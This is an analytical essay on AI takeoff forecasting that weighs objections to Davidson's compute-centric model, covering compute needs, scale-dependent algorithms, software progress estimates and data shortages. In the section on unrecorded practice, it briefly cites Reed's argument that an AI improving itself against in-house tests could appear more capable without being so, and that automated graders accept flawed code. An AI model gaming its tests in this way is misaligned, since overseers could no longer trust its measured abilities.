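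A wide gap would slow takeoff less if AI research is among the easier work to automate. The reviewer thought this possible, because programmers can often check code automatically, researchers have plenty of benchmarks to aim at, and little of the work is physical. In that case AI would speed up its own development early in crossing the gap. The reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did if something like Davidson's model holds, but also saw a good chance that a new algorithmic trick would make takeoff much faster.

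### Tasks that automation creates

In the model, full automation means that AI can do all the cognitive tasks that people did for pay in 2022. If automation creates new jobs that AI can't do, people would still have work even if AI could do all the 2022 tasks. This affects the forecast because the explosive growth it predicts depends on AI replacing all human labour, including in research.

Davidson replied that users who expect many new tasks can adjust two inputs. They can lower the parameter that determines how easily output from one task makes up for a shortage in another, so that the automated tasks count for less, and they should read the AGI requirement as covering any new tasks. The critic objected that this makes the requirement depend on the forecast. The old task list is nearly right if takeoff is quick, but many new tasks will have appeared if it is slow, and the user has to guess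 how hard they are before running the model that is meant to estimate how long takeoff lasts. The critic concluded that anyone who expects important new tasks should not use the model.

That seems too strong for the modelled interval, which stays well defined as long as the list of tasks is fixed. It is a better objection to the claim that the world economy would be transformed by the end of the interval. New tasks can also help AI. The reviewer pointed out that AI will probably do kinds of cognitive work that people never could, which would add to output, and perhaps to research, before AI mastered every task on the human list.

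### The case that the hardest tasks are much further off

Ege Erdil, first author of *GATE*, accepts that compute drives automation, but in 2025 his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. He gave around a 30% chance of it happening within ten years.

Part of Erdil's argument concerns how much computing power AI needs to do hard work, rather than to learn how to do it. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in finding sources and writing a report, as OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks that evolution made people good at, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. For the last remote-work tasks, AI may need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces.

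Erdil then estimated when the world would have that much computing power. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or nearly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 1/2,000 of that total. If the price of computation keeps falling at its current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data-centre computing, it will have about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years.

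Davidson's definition of automation also requires enough computing power to replace the people who do a task, so Erdil's argument applies directly to the modelled interval. The two disagree about whether training or running AI is the tighter constraint. In Davidson's best guess, whoever trains an AGI has more than enough chips to run it. If training AGI takes much less than 10³⁶ FLOP, as many forecasters now think, those spare chips won't exist, and the computing power needed to run AI could determine when the last tasks are automated.

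Erdil's other argument extrapolates revenue. He estimated that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and found that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. This is weaker evidence because Nvidia's revenue shows what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI can do. Companies could automate the work for far less than the whole wage bill, or spend that much and still fail to automate it.

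Figures from OpenAI fit Erdil's expectation that hard work will use a lot of compute. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agent usage a day at list prices in October 2026, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had risen by 62% in a month, so OpenAI evidently considers the work worth paying for.

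### How unevenly AI has improved

Forecasters would like to measure the curve instead of assuming it, but they lack a scale for ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does when each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A few more points on a benchmark might be a trivial gain or a transformative one. In Lewis's view, benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another or what the returns to scale are. The share of paid work that AI can do would be a proper quantity, which is why Davidson chose it, but nobody observes it directly.

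Time horizon is the most popular substitute, and it too has an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks under half an hour are therefore bunched together in difficulty, much as a small gap would imply, while longer ones are spread out.

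In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the widest survey of ordinary work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and had people with experience of the work grade the answers. They found that AI improves gradually across tasks (a rising tide) rather than going abruptly from failing at a set of tasks to succeeding at them (a crashing wave). Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without editing. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take people ten times longer, a much gentler decline than in METR's software tasks.

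Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, and they improved at a similar pace on short and long tasks. On that trend, the length of task they can do at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The survey's tasks ran from about six minutes to five days, or roughly ten doublings, so models would reach a given success rate on the longest tasks a little over two years after reaching it on the shortest. That narrow spread favours a short takeoff.

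Mertens and colleagues used only tasks where a language model seemed likely to save time, put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. They left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Even among the tasks they tested, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation and repair. They also found that larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. The order in which AI becomes able to do tasks may therefore depend on how developers raise effective compute, which a single curve can't represent.

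Differences between kinds of work are larger inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between August and mid-October 2026, the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The trend was similar across task lengths, however. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability.

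Benchmarks seem to be drawn from easier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google measured on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figure for the same model was 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark lengths were converted from a general index of scores. Some of the tasks that researchers give the models may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But a factor of 30 is too large to be entirely noise.

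Part of the reason may be that developers can most easily train AI by trial and error where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, while models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

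If this kind of work is the hardest to automate, AI could cover most checkable tasks quickly and take much longer over the rest, as Erdil and the reviewer both expect. AI is improving at this work too. The best models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and according to Newsroom America, newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain hard to establish.

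## The objection that new algorithms are not extra compute

In Davidson's framework, every invention raises the software multiplier, which has the same effect as buying more chips. Critics object for two reasons. Some think present methods would never lead to full automation at any scale, so the forecast assumes an invention that nobody has made. Others expect AI to keep improving but argue that a new method changes how much each additional FLOP is worth, which no single multiplier can describe.

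### Whether present methods could be enough

A sceptic who reviewed Davidson's report in late 2023 argued that language models lack abstraction, the ability to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases. People do this all the time and call it common sense. The sceptic argued that language models learn which words tend to go together, and that extra compute makes them better at this but brings them no closer to learning rules.

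The sceptic had plenty of evidence. A model that had learned that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany often couldn't name the ninth chancellor when asked. Models could predict what a short Python program would print, but failed after a small change to the rules of the language. They got worse at multiplication as the numbers got longer, which suggests that they had never learned the method. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised text doesn't help, the best program scored 31% and people averaged 84%. The sceptic expected researchers to solve the problem one day, but only after a major breakthrough or two. Until then, AI would make most workers more productive without replacing them.

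The ARC result lasted about a year. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, according to Longterm Wiki. In November 2026 mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This problem about prime numbers had been open since 1859, so nobody could have copied the proof from a training text. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

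It is harder to tell whether the sceptic was wrong about scaling. OpenAI made o3 by using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, not by enlarging the models of 2023. So the sceptic may have been right that AI needed something new, but wrong about how long that would take.

Davidson's assumption that the algorithms of 2020 would be enough is also hard to test. The experts he imagines have years to experiment and might have discovered reasoning training in that time, and nobody has come close to a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP. Forecasters need to know whether developers already have every kind of method that full automation requires. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that they don't, and that a different paradigm will eventually replace language models.

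### A new algorithm can change the exponent

The Full Takeoff Model multiplies hardware by software. The external reviewer who criticised Davidson's evidence for the gap thought this was an equally serious problem. The reviewer thought software belonged in the exponent, because some inventions help more when a developer has more compute.

The reviewer's example was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017, reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares each word directly with the words before it. In 2021 Droppo and Elibol trained both kinds of network on speech. In both cases the loss fell towards the same floor as a power of compute, but the exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The two curves cross at C₀, about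 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the networks do equally well. Equating the losses gives:

LSTM compute ÷ C₀ = (transformer compute ÷ C₀)^1.18

The exponent of 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. A transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about ten times as much. At 10³⁶ FLOP, the LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much. A forecaster who measured the advantage at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed it was constant would underestimate it by a factor of about 150 at 10³⁶. The reviewer thought an advance of this size might come every five to ten years, and three of them would compound the error to a factor of several million.

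These factors affect the date of AGI more than the length of takeoff. Suppose a future design improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and from the same crossing point. Davidson's compute requirement for AGI would fall almost 500-fold, from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³³, and his requirement for 20% of tasks would fall from 10³² to about 10³⁰. The gap between the two requirements would shrink only from 4 OOMs to 3.4, or 15%. Davidson's median takeoff is about three years, so the narrower gap would shorten it by roughly half a year.

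### Removing the innovations one at a time

Droppo and Elibol compared only two designs, and only on speech. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran a broader test on text in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

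Researchers ran ablations, which remove or swap one part of a system to measure its contribution. They changed a small transformer's activation function, its way of encoding word order, its normalisation, its learning-rate schedule or its optimiser, then measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM at this scale, but multiplying the separate gains together gives 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap.

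Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the advantages grew with scale. A transformer with modern components had an exponent of 0.093 and one with components from around 2017 had 0.089, so six years of refinements had hardly changed the exponent. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067. The modern transformer's was 1.39 times as large, a bigger change than in the reviewer's example. If a future invention raised the exponent by the same factor, Davidson's gap would shrink from 4 OOMs to about 2.9.

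Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor by 2023 | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | yes |
| Balancing model size and training text (Hoffmann's rule) | 3.7 | yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | they assumed not |

The two changes whose benefit grows with compute make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and those whose benefit doesn't depend on scale make up roughly 10%. Most of the gain that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions therefore came from two that became more valuable as training runs grew.

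This also makes the rate of software progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a series of increasingly large transformers all used the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word, their algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore report rapid software progress in years when nobody invented a new algorithm.

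The evidence for this comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from runs of around 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope changes the result a lot. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. They ran no experiments on data, tokenizers (which cut text into units) or mixture-of-experts, and they tested no innovations from after 2023, including reasoning models. The experiments give much stronger support for the claim that some algorithms gain from scale than for any particular estimate of the gain.

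### What happens when compute stops growing

If new algorithms help more at larger scales, hardware and software growth aren't independent, and their rates can't simply be added. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more slowly once the largest training run uses as many of the world's AI chips as it can. If software progress depends on scale, it would slow then too, and takeoff would last longer.

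Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that progress would have come from the transformer. Progress at constant compute may have been even slower, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold and 20-fold, in which the gain grows with scale.

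Forethought doesn't conclude that future progress must be slow. Larger runs may make new inventions worthwhile and easier to spot, because a method that barely beats a well-tuned rival at a small scale may win easily at a larger one. If so, the past is a poor guide to how many inventions remain, and AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips might find more or fewer than the historical record implies.

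Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect is real but thinks it is small. He is considering a scenario where AI does AI research and software improves at an accelerating rate without more hardware. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. The company would report an algorithmic gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the new algorithms on the old budget. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

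The correction is modest because the company compares algorithms a year apart, and compute only tripled in that time, whereas Gundlach's comparison spans many orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

### How fast software improves

Published estimates of software progress run from about 20% a year to sixfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

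The low estimates count only improvements to the learning algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that, excluding the transformer, changes to architectures, optimisers and the like have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He suspects that higher figures count some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, its engineers may have to work hard just to keep them as busy as before. Counting that work as a software gain on top of the hardware gain would inflate the total. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model.

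As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better data a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5 and engineering optimisations a factor of 2.5. This division is his guess, but it shows how costs can fall this much while the algorithms themselves improve slowly.

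Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements to the models made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient over the whole period, about 24% a year, and improvements to data contributed more. But Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because many of them made very large training runs possible. Such runs tend to fail because calculations become unstable or memory runs out. A compute multiplier can't describe inventions that prevent these failures, because without them the extra FLOP would have been useless.

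The high estimates are based on what finished models can do. Epoch AI compares its benchmark index with training compute data to work out how much of each gain came from compute and how much from software. Ho and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated software progress at about sixfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
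| Patel and Han | model designs at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.2× |
| Byrnes | learning algorithms after the transformer | 1.3× |
| Davidson's 2023 model | all software, early growth rate | 1.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstruction against LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | his guess in 2025 | about 4× |
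| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | software's part in gains on benchmarks | about 6× |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then without any help from AI, four orders of magnitude of effective compute take almost five years if software improves 1.3-fold a year and 2.7 years if it improves sixfold. The sixfold rate seems closer to what Davidson's model needs, since the model is about ability at work and developers use every kind of improvement they can find. But that rate also depends most on outsiders' estimates of compute.

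Those estimates may be poor. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he also thinks people usually overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, is at least five times McCandlish's figure. If outsiders credit Claude's progress to compute that Anthropic never used, they underestimate how much its software contributed.

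### Whether software is just whatever is left over

Kaplan's account fits effective compute easily, perhaps too easily, because almost any advance counts as software. The multiplier is informative only if different ways of measuring it give about the same result.

It often doesn't. Kaplan published a comparison of loss before reinforcement learning with an index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

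| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 leads on the index by 12 points, so a single scale of effective compute can't rank both models correctly on both measures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Developers measure pretraining loss before that stage, so it doesn't reflect the gain.

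Reinforcement learning doesn't help equally with every task. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. If so, the software multiplier for reasoning training would be large for some kinds of work and close to 1 for others.

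In 2026, by contrast, Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster, while two indices of general capability showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that could explain the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use long answers.

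The sudden fall in loss may not mean that software progress sped up. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it succeeded around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute went into a finished model at once. On this account, software had been improving steadily, but the improvement didn't show in the company's releases. gw offers this as the default explanation, without insisting that it is true.

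Effective compute still has some use as a summary. Over several years and many orders of magnitude, loss has fallen while scores on almost everything have risen. In Pachocki's data, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But Davidson's whole takeoff lasts about three years. Over a period that short, a measure that can rank two models in the wrong order is a weak basis for predicting which tasks AI will be able to do next.

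### A missing method can lengthen takeoff or end it suddenly

Suppose full automation does need a method that nobody has found. If AI can't do even 20% of tasks without it, takeoff starts later but needn't last longer. If AI gets past 20% and then stalls for lack of the method, the wait becomes part of takeoff, and nobody knows how to estimate its length. Compute would keep growing during the wait, though, so developers might automate the remaining tasks quickly once they had the method.

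A single invention can also carry AI suddenly across a wide gap. Davidson put the probability of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at only about 6%, but the external reviewer thought a sudden advance was much more likely. Well before the first reasoning models, the reviewer said that having a model write out its reasoning was a qualitative change, like going from snap judgements to deliberate thought. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a similar trick had taken AI "rapidly over the finish line in the next few years".

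The reviewer was right about where the next big advance would come from, but that advance was much smaller than the jump Davidson had in mind. GPT-4o and o1 came out about seven months apart and had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the capability index. Epoch AI's similar index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, roughly twice its pace before reasoning models. If the two indices have comparable scales, reasoning training produced about two years of progress at the old pace in seven months.

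The longer-lasting effect of reasoning training was on the speed of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same one-off gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had a year earlier. If that is right, reasoning training doubled the speed of progress once at each company, and forecasters who expect the speed to double again need another reason.

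Byrnes expects a more abrupt takeoff from whatever replaces language models. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best efficiency an approach allows soon after serious work on it begins. He also expects the new kind of AI to need very little compute to train, so developers could test ideas much faster. Few orders of magnitude of compute or software progress would then separate a weak system from a very capable one. Byrnes considers the history of language models only weak support for this, and the low compute requirement is a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If he is right, we can infer almost nothing from the size of Davidson's gap about how long takeoff will last, because the systems that cross it will not follow the same relationship between effective compute and capability.

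## The objection that data is a separate input

Davidson's formula for effective compute has no separate term for data. Better training data counts as better software, which improves in the model when people or AI systems do more research. Critics object that research doesn't produce much of the data AI needs. Extra chips don't speed up the collection of this data, because it depends on experts writing out how they work, firms letting someone record their staff, and customers accepting or rejecting the results.

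A multiplier also can't make up for a complete lack of data. With a thousand recorded examples of a job, an algorithm that learns ten times more from each example does as well as the old algorithm would with ten thousand, but with no examples it has nothing to learn from. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that developers have no recorded examples of most paid work.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

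Davidson answered the objection in a September 2026 essay for Forethought, where he now works. He distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Developers may lack quantity, meaning more data of a kind they already have, such as encyclopedia articles. They may lack quality, meaning data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard maths problems. Or they may lack coverage, meaning data on skills missing from their collection. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no records of anyone building one.

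In 2023 critics worried mostly about the quantity and quality of data. The sceptic who doubted that language models could work out rules also noticed that Davidson's formula leaves out data, and expected the supply to get worse. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated in 2022 that developers might use up the world's high-quality text by 2026. Authors and a picture agency were suing AI companies for copying their work, and The New York Times had started removing its articles from training datasets. AI-written text was spreading across the web, and Shumailov and colleagues had found that models trained on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data. The sceptic compared this to repeatedly taking a photograph of a photograph.

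Some of this came true. Davidson accepts that shortages of good text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and he thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text. The overall pace held up because developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own practice data by attempting tasks that a program can score. Developers now also generate training text. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an AI that writes many maths problems, of which the developer keeps only those whose answers check out. Purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human material. The lawsuits haven't stopped companies from training new models. The two sides now disagree mostly about coverage.

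### How much of software progress comes from data

If better data accounts for much of past software progress, forecasters who extrapolate that progress are also assuming that data will keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that data did play a large part. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gap that large.

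Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for it. Surge AI, which sells training data, reached over $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks, and most of the difference probably comes from their training data.

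Some of the apparent software progress comes from how forecasters count compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Forecasters usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like software progress. Epoch AI isn't convinced that data explains the whole trend, because some estimates leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. But models became more capable in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that improve with scale.

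The cleanest test is to train old model designs on new data and new designs on old data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for such experiments to isolate the role of data. The researchers who used small models to estimate gains from model design at 24% a year ran one. They trained combinations of each year's model recipe and each year's public text collection, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

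The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The makers of the newest collection could draw on the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out pages that would improve a model. The models had learned from different texts, so the researchers couldn't compare their losses directly. Instead, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, to work out how much compute each improvement saved.

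| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Newer data | 12× | 1.51× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains combined. But changing both yields a gain far below 3.7 × 12, or 44, so the savings overlap and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

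The researchers warn against concluding that model design mattered little, since it made larger runs possible. Careful selection of text may also help small models most, because they can learn only a limited amount, while a large model may do best on almost everything available. The biggest runs in the experiment used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4. Most of the datasets were filtered from the same web crawl, and developers can't keep improving that data forever by discarding pages. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or data from hired experts, which is where companies now spend their money.

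Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, also points to how quickly rivals catch up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Outsiders can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't see its training tricks, so he concludes that data must drive most progress. Published research and staff who change jobs could also explain part of the rapid catch-up. Still, together with the experiment, this evidence makes a reasonable case that data supplies at least half of software progress.

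### Practice that nobody has recorded

Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thinks the web contains the wrong kind of text for most jobs. Programmers work in text, so the web holds an enormous amount of actual programming. For most other jobs it holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, can write persuasively about strategy in the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work to make the same progress in AI coding.

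Companies have been filling the gaps by hand, by building environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. According to Reed, the firm Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one fault seen in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds environments for several AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. His company needs specialists who can attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and there are few good ones to hire. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

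Patel reports the same thing from data vendors' job advertisements, which look for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic merger paperwork or write market research. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Patel (2025) had argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies wouldn't train models in skills like these if they were close to building something that learns as people do. That is weak evidence, because a company that expected to have such a system in two years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime.

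Patel doesn't think this stops AI from doing ordinary office work. Developers can train a model on common tasks, however inefficiently, because they spread the cost over billions of uses. He expects difficulty with jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. If he is right, AI would reach Davidson's 20% threshold on tasks with plenty of data, and the remaining tasks would be much harder to automate, which would widen the gap between 20% and 100%.

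Reed thinks simulation can't supply the missing practice either, because an AI company can't check whether a simulation is right without access to the real task. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-bench, a popular test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself against tests inside a data centre would seem to get more capable without actually doing so. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed also argues that some of the information, such as what customers prefer, doesn't exist until a product is on sale and customers have to choose.

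The first of his two arguments is weaker. People do most paid work every day, so most of the practice he calls non-existent does happen and could be recorded. Information that only a market can generate is harder to obtain, but people don't have it in advance either. A manager, for example, launches a product without knowing how it will sell. The lack of this information limits how quickly AI could become much better than people at such work, but the modelled interval ends when AI matches them.

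### How much data a learner needs

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. Patel estimates that a person who takes in about 2,000 words an hour has seen about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, about 50,000 to a million times as many. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as practice, Patel estimates that the total is three or four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla needed for their cars.

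Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so developers might hope to close the gap by making models bigger. Patel uses the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to show that they can't:

loss = floor + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When a developer balances N and D for a given compute budget, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the size of the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. D could then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel's rounded figure is ten. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, so he concludes that they must be on a different curve.

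Comparisons like these make people seem to learn faster than they do, because people already have relevant knowledge when they start learning to drive. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognise objects, ladders or dangers by sight. Completion time rose from under two minutes to over 20. People learn a new game quickly largely because they already know things like what a ladder is for.

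Patel replies that whatever people inherit from evolution can't amount to much data. The human genome takes up about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Sight and hearing give a child far more data than words alone, but people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent. His better point is that AI still needs a great deal of data after its initial training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a model trained on most of the web still needs many experts for each new skill. Nobody has yet built a program that could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of games and videos and 30 hours in a car.

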